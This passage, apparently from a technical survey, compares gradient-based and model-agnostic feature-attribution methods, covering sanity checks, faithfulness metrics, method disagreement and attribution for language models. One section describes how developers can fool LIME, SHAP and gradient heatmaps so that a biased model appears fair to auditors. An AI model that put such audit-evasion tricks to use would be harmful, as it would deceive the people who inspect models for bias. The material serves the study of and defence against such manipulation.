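Lundstrom and Razaviyayn count SmoothGrad, which uses gradients, and SHAP, which does not, among the invariant methods. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients are also invariant. Because SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients describe only the function, they resemble pedagogical methods such as TREPAN more than decompositional ones.

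### Is the wiring information or an artefact?

Sundararajan and colleagues consider it a fault if attribution scores depend on how the network computes its output. Attribution is defined as assigning credit for an output to the inputs, without reference to the steps in between. A network often has more parameters than it needs, so training can end at different weights that compute the same function, depending on the random starting point. If a bank trained two such networks, DeepLIFT could give a loan applicant two different explanations of the same decision by the same function.

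The argument is convincing if the applicant wants to know how the inputs affect the decision, but much weaker if an engineer wants to know how the network reached it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that scores which violate invariance may carry information about the architecture, and the engineer may want that information. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not address "the logic employed by the network".

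Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give an example of how a network's wiring can be informative. Several of them helped invent LRP. They studied ResNet-34, an image network with skip connections, which carry a layer's values past the next few layers and add them back unchanged. Unlike methods that treat the network as a single function, LRP can divide a heatmap into a part that passes through the skip connection and a part that passes through the weights. When they randomised the weights of one late layer, the weighted part changed greatly and the skip part hardly at all. This division explains why the network's class scores also stayed similar.

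But a score can depend on the wiring without describing it correctly. Suppose a network has two hidden units and only receives inputs of 0 or more:

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- h2 = max(0, x2)
- f = h1 − h2

The two x2 terms cancel, so f always equals x1. At (1, 1), h1 is 2, h2 is 1 and f is 1. One LRP rule, the z⁺ rule, divides relevance only among positive contributions. It gives all the relevance to h1 and then splits it equally between the inputs, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5). For a network that outputs x1 directly, the same rule gives (1, 0).

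The function ignores x2, so x2's score of 0.5 is wrong. The score also misrepresents how the network computes the function, because it leaves out the path through h2 that cancels x2's effect. DeepLIFT follows both paths and, with a reference of (0, 0), gives scores of (1, 0). Each backward rule therefore needs its own evidence that it reflects the network's computation.

### Randomising weights and labels

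Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a minimum requirement: a heatmap that explains a trained network should change if the network loses what it learned. They designed two tests of this:

- In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the heatmaps before and after. In one version they started at the output and worked down layer by layer, and in another they randomised one layer at a time.
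- In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The experiments used Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and smaller networks that classify images of clothing and handwritten digits. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their heatmaps barely changed even after all the weights were randomized.

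The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on how one compared the heatmaps. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised many layers of Inception, the bird in the input image was still visible in the heatmaps, because both methods multiply by the input, whatever the weights are. However, the signs of the scores had changed, and the rank correlation with the original scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers.

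Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained network. For some methods, the two looked strikingly similar. One can see why in a network with one convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the surrounding units are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform area, but the pattern changes at an edge, so even random weights can produce a heatmap that outlines the object. A person who sees the outline may mistake it for evidence that the network recognised the object by its shape.

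*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) corrected part of the result. It confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code had kept the guided backpropagation heatmaps identical when the early layers were randomised. Without the bug, the heatmaps still did not change when only the last layer of the VGG-16 network was randomised. This is still a serious failure, because the last layer determines the predicted class.

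### Why some backward rules lose the class

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image in a simple untrained network. The network has one layer of many random filters, followed by random output weights. The argument has four steps:

1. A filter is active for a patch of the image only if it matches the patch to some degree.
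2. The backward pass adds up the active filters, each multiplied by its output weight.
3. For the plain gradient, these output weights are as often negative as positive, so the sum looks like random noise.
4. Guided backpropagation discards the negative ones. The rest is a positively weighted sum of filters that match the patch, and with enough filters this sum looks like the patch itself.

Changing the class changes the output weights, but the average of the matching filters stays nearly the same. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough for a close match when each filter covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. Deconvolution produces noise in this simple network, but it behaves like guided backpropagation if the network also has max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small area.

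The theorem is about random weights, but Nie and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a trained VGG-16. For a photograph of a tabby cat, the heatmaps from guided backpropagation and deconvolution hardly changed when the researchers computed them for other, randomly chosen classes, whereas the plain gradient changed considerably.

Sixt and colleagues found a different cause in methods that pass back only positive shares, such as LRP with the z⁺ rule. Suppose every layer has two units. At each step back, the first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes on 40% and 60%. Two classes start with all their relevance on different units:

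| Layers passed | Relevance for class 1 | Relevance for class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.56, 0.44) |

The difference between the classes shrinks by 70% with every layer, so after ten layers the two explanations are practically identical. Sixt and colleagues prove that this convergence occurs in long products of non-negative matrices under fairly mild conditions. Negative shares can prevent it by letting differences persist or grow.

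Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network. They compared heatmaps for the correct class and a random one with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. Most of the modified backward rules scored very close to 1, meaning their heatmaps barely changed with the class, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Of the modified rules, only DeepLIFT and the LRP rule that equals gradient times input clearly avoided this problem. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions affect each other, and when they removed this feature, its heatmaps also became nearly independent of the class.

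The modified rules therefore use the network's weights, but mostly those of the early layers, which respond to edges and textures. Combining rules helps only partly. When LRP used a rule with negative shares in the last layers of VGG-16 and the usual rules in the layers before them, the later layers could strengthen or weaken whole areas of the heatmap but couldn't change the details within them.

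### Replies to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the 2018 tests used unsuitable tasks. If an image contains only a digit, an untrained network may respond to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to, and a trained network should respond to it too. Similar heatmaps from the two networks are therefore weak evidence that the method ignores what the network learned.

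Researchers have designed tasks for which the correct heatmap should differ from that of an untrained network. In one task, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to identify the digit and another the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, each image joined two photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object, while the heatmaps from the untrained networks covered both objects.

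This shows that guided backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. But Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, whose early layers had learned to respond to different things. They didn't compare explanations for two classes from one network, as Nie and colleagues did, so their results don't address that objection.

Binder and colleagues raised two further objections to the weight test. One is that it favors noisy heatmaps. SSIM depends on how the two heatmaps vary together, so two heatmaps of random speckles get a very low similarity score, which counts as a good result. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, which may help them pass.

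The other objection is that a correct heatmap should stay partly the same when the later layers' weights are randomized. For example, if the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no change to the later layers can make the lake affect the prediction. Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. Suppose the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group of the same size. By their theorem, if the stronger group's contribution is positive, the probability that the weaker group's contribution exceeds it is at most about 3%.

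Binder and colleagues also covered the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs with blurred patches and measured the effect on the prediction. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although guided backpropagation did worse than those three on the weight test. They conclude that the weight test can show whether randomisation affects a method at all, but not which of two methods that pass is better.

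These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. But they don't fully answer Sixt and colleagues, who also found nearly identical heatmaps for different classes in a trained network with nothing randomised. Some similarity is expected because both classes use the same early layers, but nearly identical heatmaps can't explain why the network chose one class over the other.

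Later work has mostly kept the test as a basic check. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT and every tested method that leaves the gradient unmodified respond to randomised weights. According to Deng and colleagues, the proof by Nie and colleagues made researchers more cautious about guided backpropagation and deconvolution. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that the modified methods' heatmaps represent the information in the input that the network used, and that it is a mistake to read them as scores. If that is right, the heatmaps may still help find misleading cues in the data, but they aren't attributions in the usual sense.

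*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) adapted the weight test to networks that plan delivery routes. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT ranked the stops on a route by their importance for the next decision. Afifi altered the top-ranked stop and measured how often the decision changed, both for the trained network and for a copy with random weights. If the two rates are about the same, the ranking may come from the architecture rather than from what the network learned. The attributions passed more clearly for networks designed to process graphs than for a standard attention network, so the result depends on the network as well as the method.

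### How far the parallel with rule extraction holds

The 1995 classification of rule extraction combined two criteria: whether a method looks inside the network, and whether its explanation describes the individual units. For attribution, the two often come apart:

| Attribution methods | Use the network's internals | Can differ between equivalent networks | Closest class of rule extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
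| Occlusion, LIME, Shapley values | no | no | pedagogical |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | yes | no | pedagogical in what they describe |
| DeepLIFT, LRP with the z⁺ rule | yes | yes | decompositional |

The approach in the middle row resembles Thrun's validity interval analysis, which used the weights without giving each hidden unit its own rule. DeepLIFT and LRP come closest to decompositional methods because they score every unit while working backward through the network and combine these scores into scores for the inputs. Gradient-related methods therefore parallel decompositional methods in how they access the network, as Zhang and colleagues propose, but only some of them do so in what they explain.

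Even DeepLIFT and LRP produce attribution scores rather than rules. Zhang and colleagues rank four types of explanation from most to least explanatory: rules, the meaning of hidden units, attribution and examples. They point out that a heatmap is an incomplete explanation that a person has to finish. If it highlights a dog's ear, one viewer may infer that the network recognised the dog by its ear, while another may infer something else.

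A rule also makes a general claim, which a single exception would refute. For example, a unit with weights 4, 3 and −6 and a bias of −2 fires if x3 is false and at least one of x1 and x2 is true. The rule "if x1 is true and x3 is false, the unit fires" applies to every input that meets its two conditions. An attribution covers only one input. For the ceiling function (x1 + x2, capped at 1), Integrated Gradients gives x1 a score of 0.67 at (1, 0.5), but that doesn't determine its score at (1, 0.6), which is about 0.63.

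Attribution can also leave out a condition that a rule has to include. If x1 and x2 are true and x3 is false, the three features contribute 4, 3 and 0 to the unit's weighted sum, relative to an input of all zeros. Feature x3 scores zero because it equals its reference value, even though the unit would not have fired if x3 had been true. However, the scores show that x1 contributes more than x2, which the rule does not show.

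### Attribution to hidden units

Attribution comes closer to decomposition when it scores hidden units as well as inputs. It can measure how much each activation in a layer contributes to the output, or how much each input feature contributes to the activation of one hidden unit. Together, the two kinds of score describe steps in the computation.

In *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, Odense (2019) combined this idea with rule extraction, looking for M-of-N rules for each layer of several deep networks. Odense generally found rules that were both simple and accurate for the final layer only. Errors would also compound if the rules for all the layers were combined. If the rules for each of four layers were right 95% of the time, and any error made the final answer wrong, the combined rules would be right only about 81% of the time.

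Odense therefore used rules only for the final layer, with hidden units as the conditions, and then used attribution to show which parts of the image activated each unit. One version used LIME for the attribution and another used gradients. The rules show how the network combines hidden units, which a heatmap can't show, and the heatmaps give a rough idea of what the units respond to. This approach explains the early layers only through their effect on these units.

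Both approaches, altering values and using gradients, also work on hidden units. Activation patching is occlusion applied to a hidden unit. It runs the network on one input but replaces the unit's activation with its value from a run on another input, and measures the change in the output. Attribution patching estimates the same change by multiplying the gradient of the output with respect to the unit's activation by the difference between the two activations.

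Network A illustrates both. At (3, 1), its two inner ReLUs output 3 and 1, and at the reference (0, 0) they both output 0. Replacing the activations one at a time gives:

| Hidden unit replaced | New output | Effect by activation patching | Estimate by attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x1), from 3 to 0 | max(0, 0 − 1 − 1) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 × (3 − 0) = 3 |
| max(0, x2), from 1 to 0 | max(0, 3 − 1 − 0) = 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 × (1 − 0) = −1 |

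The estimate is exact for the second unit but three times too large for the first, because the gradient doesn't reflect that the outer ReLU stops the output from falling below 0. Gradients can be inaccurate for large changes, but using them takes much less computation. For a network with 10,000 hidden units, activation patching takes 10,000 extra runs to test each unit separately, while attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them with two runs and one backward pass. An explainer can use the estimates to find promising units and then check those by activation patching.

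In network B, the first inner ReLU outputs 2 instead of 3. Activation patching still gives an effect of 1, but attribution patching now gives 2. The attribution patching estimate does not match the measured effect in either network. The difference between the two estimates is not itself an objection, even though the networks are equivalent, because the question is about the units and the two networks have different units.

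Both kinds of patching need white-box access, because the explainer has to read activations and, for activation patching, overwrite them. Access therefore no longer matters when choosing between gradients and interventions inside the network. The choice depends only on how much compute each takes and how accurate it is.

Afifi's study of route planners used interventions to check a different kind of claim about hidden activations. Afifi looked for directions, or patterns of activation across many units, that correlated with known constraints on a delivery problem, such as time windows. Afifi then pushed the activations along each direction to see whether the matching constraint responded as predicted. The tests succeeded for every constraint in all six networks, but the success rate for individual directions was only 48% to 59%. Afifi attributes this to some of the networks spreading a constraint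 over several directions, each of which captures only part of it. In 1996, Craven had raised much the same objection to reading rules from single units.

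## Which family is more faithful, and which can be fooled

An attribution is faithful if its scores match what the model does, whether or not they look plausible to people. Nobody knows the correct scores for a real network, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, and neither family does consistently better on these tests. The results depend more on the test, the model and the reference input than on whether a method uses gradients. A dishonest developer can also fool both families, using different tricks for each.

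### How researchers measure faithfulness

Most tests change the input and check whether the output responds as the scores suggest:

- Deletion removes features one at a time, starting with the highest score, and averages the output along the way. A low average is better, because it means that the output fell quickly.
- Insertion starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order. A high average is better.
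- Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output after removing only the top few features. A large fall is better.
- Sufficiency is the fall after removing everything except the top few features. A small fall is better.
- Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict changes in the output. A low value is better.

To calculate infidelity, the tester subtracts a random list of amounts I from the input, predicts the fall in the output by multiplying each amount by that feature's score, and averages the squared error:

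infidelity = average of [I1·a1 + ... + In·an − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. One of their examples, about a rejected loan applicant, makes it easy to see why. A short credit history (x1) and heavy use of credit limits (x2) together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments (x3) add 3 and recent credit inquiries (x4) add 2.5. If 1 means that the applicant has a problem and 0 means that they don't, the model is:

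f = 4·x1·x2 + 3·x3 + 2.5·x4

The applicant has all four problems, so the risk score is 9.5. With an applicant who has none of them as the reference, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both split the joint effect and give (2, 2, 3, 2.5). Occlusion and the plain gradient both give (4, 4, 3, 2.5), because removing either x1 or x2 removes the whole joint effect. The tests give these results:

| Test | Occlusion and gradient | Shapley values and Integrated Gradients | Better |
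|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, top feature | 4 | 3 | occlusion and gradient |
| Sufficiency, top feature | 9.5 | 6.5 | Shapley and Integrated Gradients |
| Infidelity, removing one random feature | 0 | 2 | occlusion and gradient |
| Infidelity, removing all four | 16 | 0 | Shapley and Integrated Gradients |
| Deletion | 4.6 | 4.0 | Shapley and Integrated Gradients |
| Insertion | 4.1 | 4.7 | Shapley and Integrated Gradients |

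Infidelity results reverse depending on which changes the tester makes. Each column contains one method from each family, so access to gradients doesn't explain any of these differences.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight criteria for faithfulness in a common form. Some check whether the scores predict changes in the output, some whether the output depends on the highlighted features, and some whether those features alone are enough to produce the output. They argue that the word "faithful" doesn't determine which criteria an explanation should claim to meet, so the choice has to depend on how people will use the explanation.

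Their main case is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley value. In the example, a notice limited to two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. But if the applicant's credit use was recorded wrongly, correcting it would lower the risk score by 4, more than fixing either named problem. The notice would give the applicant no reason to check that record. Ranking by single-feature effects isn't always better, because it leaves out two problems that each trigger the same penalty, as in the "1 OR 1" example.

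### Tests that resemble the method

As Han and colleagues found, a deletion test can favour methods that alter the input in the same way as the test does.

In the investment example, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2 with 100,000 dollars in x1 and 1,000 in x2, the choice of test determines which method looks more faithful, even though the model and the attribution scores stay the same. Occlusion replaces each investment with 0 and ranks x1 first, because removing x1 lowers the prediction by 105,000 dollars, compared with 10,000 for x2. A deletion test that also fills in zeros measures the same changes, so it favours this ranking. The plain gradient ranks x2 first. A test that moves each investment by one dollar favours that ranking, because the prediction changes by 1.05 dollars for x1 and 10 for x2.

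*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for linear models in general, the best methods on the deletion test depend on how the test changes the input. When it fills in zeros, the best are occlusion, RISE, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. When it adds uniform noise, the best are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. Two of the four methods that do best with zeros use gradients, so filling in zeros doesn't favor only model-agnostic methods.

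The problem also affects deep networks. Picard and colleagues ran deletion tests on more than 15 methods, using over 2,000 images and ResNet50, a standard photograph classifier. The ranking of the methods changed considerably depending on whether the deleted pixels were replaced with noise, a single colour, a local average or shuffled pixels. Insertion tests gave steadier rankings, but 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data. Replacements that removed more information also tended to produce stranger images, and none of the usual replacements avoided both leftover information and strange images.

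Similar difficulties occur with text. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that two removal-based metrics tended to favour methods that leave out one piece of text at a time. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) says that such metrics can be unfair when different methods lead to different amounts of text being removed, and proposes correcting for the expected loss of text.

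Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested existing fidelity metrics on decision trees, whose workings anyone can read, using data sets of 52,000 images. They concluded that the metrics were not reliable enough for real use.

### Retraining and known answers

Retraining the model on inputs with features removed makes such inputs part of its training data, so they are no longer unfamiliar when it is tested. The best-known version, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), averages each feature's scores over the training data, replaces the top-ranked features with an uninformative value in every example, and trains a new model. A sharp drop in accuracy means the ranking was good.

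However, ROAR partly tests the data instead of the original model. In the ice cream shop, the model used sensor A and ignored sensor B, which always showed the same temperature as A. If ROAR removes A, the new model can learn to use B and predict just as well. A would appear unimportant, although the original model used nothing else.

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, ran this test on census records, to predict income, and on credit card records, to predict default. The figures below summarise accuracy as more features are removed, so lower is better:

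| Method | Income | Credit card default |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.394 | 0.381 |
| Gradient times input | 0.394 | 0.383 |
| LIME | 0.395 | 0.374 |
| SHAP | 0.397 | 0.376 |

Gradient methods did slightly better on income and worse on credit cards, but the differences are too small to matter in practice. LIME is the only model-agnostic method in the table, because this version of SHAP used the network's internals.

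Another approach is to construct a problem with known answers. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) build small networks by hand in *XAI-Units*, so they know exactly how each one works. One network tests whether a method can assign importance to a feature whose value is zero. A heart rate of 0, for example, matters greatly to a prediction of heart trouble, but a method that multiplies by the feature's value gives it a score of 0. Another network contains features that cancel each other's effects. In some other benchmarks, only the process that generated the data is known, and a trained network may have learned something different. Building the networks by hand avoids this problem.

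### Comparisons on problems with known answers

Katakam also generated three data sets with 20 features each, most of them irrelevant, and trained a network on each. The table shows how well each method's ranking of the features matched the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The last column shows how long each method took to explain the linear test set of about 1,000 examples.

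| Method | Linear | Nonlinear, few features | Interactions | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 15 |
| SHAP, using the network's internals | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 33 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.01 |

LIME fits a linear function, so, as expected, it did best of these four methods on the linear data and worst on the other two data sets. Katakam's own gradient-based method, AGOP-IxG, matched the correct ranking best on all three, though only narrowly on the first two.

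The "correct" scores on the nonlinear data came from multiplying each feature by the gradient of the function that generated the labels. This favours similar methods, and Shapley values of the same function would have given different "correct" scores. Gradient times input scored only 0.40 and 0.43 on these data, even though the "correct" scores used the same formula. The networks' gradients probably differed from those of the original function. If so, methods also scored lower for describing the network accurately.

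In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) used functions that add up a separate effect for each feature, so each feature's true contribution was known. They trained 200 networks per setting and measured how well each method's scores correlated with the true contributions across examples. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did well when the reference was the average input, and so did model-agnostic SHAP. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad failed, with correlations around zero for continuous features.

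Koenen and Wright then changed the task to picking out the 10 features that mattered out of 20. The plain gradient was nearly perfect when the effects were linear, although it had failed to measure those effects. Some approximations of Shapley values that used the network's internals did better than model-agnostic SHAP. These simulations had no interactions or correlated features, where methods differ most, so the good agreement may not carry over to more realistic data.

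### Comparisons on images

On images, the same two methods can swap places when the test changes. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares methods on the pointing game, which checks whether the highest score falls on the labelled object, and on pixel flipping, a kind of deletion test:

| Method | Pointing game (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.93 | 5.99 |
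| SmoothGrad | 0.79 | 5.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.64 | 5.83 |
| Gradient | 0.56 | 5.91 |

LIME was best at finding the object in the pointing game and worst at pixel flipping. The pointing game assumes that the network relies on the object, so a method can fail it by correctly showing that the network relies on the background. LIME also scored whole patches of the image instead of single pixels, which may help it hit an object but makes it harder to rank pixels for deletion.

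*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), the largest comparison here, tested 17 methods with 20 metrics on photographs, medical scans and three-dimensional shapes. The metrics covered faithfulness, stability under small changes and the simplicity of the heatmap. Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients, performed best.

Klein and colleagues also checked whether different metrics ranked a method similarly. On images, the metrics usually agreed about KernelSHAP and Expected Gradients. For occlusion, gradient times input, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT, they agreed clearly better than chance in only about 27% of cases. Both groups include methods from both families. A study that uses only one or two metrics could rank occlusion or gradient times input almost anywhere.

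### The disagreement problem

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) named a problem that many practitioners had already noticed. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed for the paper, 22 almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared mainly about the top features, their order and their signs, because they knew that the values from different methods were not comparable.

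Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, so two top-five lists with three features in common score 0.6. Rank agreement also requires the features to be in the same positions. They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on three types of data:

- On records of criminal defendants, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients disagreed strongly, although both use gradients.
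- On news articles, the gradient methods were more similar to each other than to LIME or KernelSHAP. Rank agreement was still below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.
- On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001.

The results for news articles are the best evidence that the division into two families matters. The results for defendants fit the division between sensitivity and contribution instead. The photographs are harder to interpret because the two model-agnostic methods scored large patches, while the gradient methods scored single pixels. Two methods can easily agree on how to rank a few patches but disagree on how to rank thousands of pixels.

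In a second study, practitioners compared pairs of explanations and said which they would trust. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements involving it. But 86% of responses about how people resolve disagreements either described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said that the respondent didn't know what to do.

Koenen and Wright argue that the methods disagree mainly because they use different reference inputs, so one method can rank a feature first and another can rank it last without either being wrong. This explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. In the loan example, occlusion and Shapley values used the same reference but ranked the features differently because they treat joint effects differently.

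*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This might make explanations less confusing, but agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is right.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) give an example from GPT-2 Small, an older and fairly small language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's activations into many patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. A small classifier, or probe, learned to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. They scored 116 features by their contribution to the probe's prediction, then strengthened each one in GPT-2 and measured the change in how strongly it predicted "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

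The correlation between a feature's score and the size of its measured effect was 0.279 for SHAP, 0.278 for Integrated Gradients and 0.197 for gradient times input (measured from an average reference). The last correlation was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The methods' scores correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.42 to 0.80. None of the methods reliably predicted whether strengthening a feature would make the model more positive or more negative.

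These results don't compare the two families, because SHAP here also used the probe's internals. The low correlations may be partly due to the probe. The scores explain the probe, but the effects were measured in GPT-2, which may use the same features differently.

### Fooling model-agnostic methods

A dishonest developer can fool model-agnostic methods by making the model behave well on the unrealistic inputs these methods create and badly on real ones.

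Suppose a lender's records contain both annual and monthly income, which always match. If the two match, the lender's model rejects everyone in a protected group. If they don't, it decides by how long the applicant has lived at their current address. LIME's software for tables usually draws new values for all features at once, so the two incomes will almost never match, and LIME will attribute the model's decisions to time at that address.

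Shapley values are harder to fool with this trick. For example, suppose a rejected applicant belongs to the protected group and has recently moved, while the reference applicant is outside the group and has not recently moved. The two incomes still match whenever the explainer replaces both or neither, so group membership gets a score of 2/3 and the address gets 1/3.

In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a version of this attack works on LIME and SHAP. They trained a classifier to tell real inputs from altered ones and used it to switch between a biased model and a harmless one. In one case, the biased model relied on race to predict whether a defendant would reoffend.

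The obvious defence is to use more realistic inputs. In 2021, Domen Vreš and Marko Robnik-Šikonja drew the altered inputs from models that imitate the training data, and found that this made LIME and SHAP harder to fool. In the lending example, such a model would learn that the two incomes match. But an outside auditor may have to get the data to train it from the company under investigation.

### Fooling gradient-related methods

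Gradients have nearly the opposite weakness, because a function can be very steep over a tiny distance without its output changing much. Take this model:

f = x1 + 0.001·sin(10,000·x2)

The second term never changes the output by more than 0.001, so the model effectively returns x1. But at (1, 0) the gradient is (1, 10), which makes x2 look ten times as important as x1. Moving x2 from 0 to 0.0003 changes x2's gradient from 10 to about −9.9, while the output changes by less than 0.0002.

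A developer can exploit this by changing the model, as with the sine term here. In 2019, Juyeon Heo and colleagues retrained image networks with an extra penalty that pushed their heatmaps towards a misleading pattern. The networks' accuracy hardly changed, and the false heatmaps also appeared for images outside the training set. The attack worked on LRP and Grad-CAM as well as on the plain gradient.

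Someone who controls only the input can exploit it too. Also in 2019, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues made barely visible changes to photographs that left the prediction almost the same but turned the heatmap into a picture of their choice. They traced the problem to how quickly the network's gradient changes. They made the heatmaps more resistant by replacing the ReLUs with smoother functions when computing the explanation.

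Averaging also helps in the example, where SmoothGrad's expected score for x2 is practically zero with noise of standard deviation 0.01. Integrated Gradients is safe there too, because with a reference of (0, 0) the score for x2 can't exceed 0.001 in size. But completeness limits only the sum of the scores, so in a model with many pixels, large positive and negative scores can cancel out. Dombrowski and colleagues also manipulated Integrated Gradients heatmaps.

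An auditor with white-box access can compare the two families, since a trick that fools one may not fool the other. The gradient at a real applicant would show that the lender uses the protected group, and replacing x2 with another value would show that it hardly affects the sine model. But a developer can combine the tricks. If the lender added a small, steep sine term for the address, both LIME and the plain gradient would rank the address above the protected group.

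## Which family can be used on large language models

Someone who has a copy of an image classifier can usually explain its predictions with methods from either family. Companies offer many of the strongest large language models only through an interface that returns no gradients, so often only model-agnostic methods can be used on large language models. Language models also differ from image classifiers in ways that make both families harder to use.

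### What there is to explain

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its response one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities.

Attribution needs a single number as the output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the probability that the model would give the same response again. This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, so a three-token response with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36. To explain one sentence of a longer response, *ContextCite* multiplies only the probabilities of the tokens in that sentence and leaves the earlier text unchanged.

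Attribution scores should show which parts of the prompt caused the response, whether or not they support it. If a model gives a wrong answer because it misreads a sentence, that sentence should score highly even though it contradicts the answer.

Tokens are also harder to alter than pixels. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* that nobody can change a token by a tiny amount, so the smallest change is to swap it for its nearest neighbour. Prompts can also run to many thousands of tokens. Someone who wants to know which document an answer came from has little use for 10,000 separate scores, so many methods score whole sentences or documents.

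### Gradients on open models

A language model turns each token into an embedding, often of several thousand numbers. Each number has its own gradient, and how a method combines them into one score per token can change the result. Suppose a token has the embedding (0.5, 1) and the gradient there is (2, −1). Adding the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which measures sensitivity, gives 2 + 1 = 3, so the token looks important. Gradient times input, which measures contribution relative to an embedding of zeros, gives 0.5 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so the token looks irrelevant.

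Integrated Gradients needs a reference prompt. Sundararajan and colleagues used zeros. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) start from the embedding of the end-of-text token and take 20 steps to the real embeddings. Neither reference resembles a prompt anyone would write, and the points between the reference and the real embeddings generally don't correspond to any token.

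Memory is another constraint, because a backward pass needs the activations from the forward run. In a model with 32 layers, one set of 4,096 numbers per token in each layer comes to about 1.3 billion numbers for a 10,000-token prompt, or 2.6 gigabytes at two bytes each, and every layer produces several such sets. Software can save memory by keeping only some activations and recomputing the rest, but this takes longer.

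LRP needed new rules for transformers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that the older rules didn't cover normalisation, which rescales a layer's values, or the multiplication of two signals, which attention uses to weight information from other tokens. If the signals are 3 and 2, their product is 6. Gradient times input gives 6 to each, for a total of 12. AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives each signal half of the relevance, so the total stays at 6.

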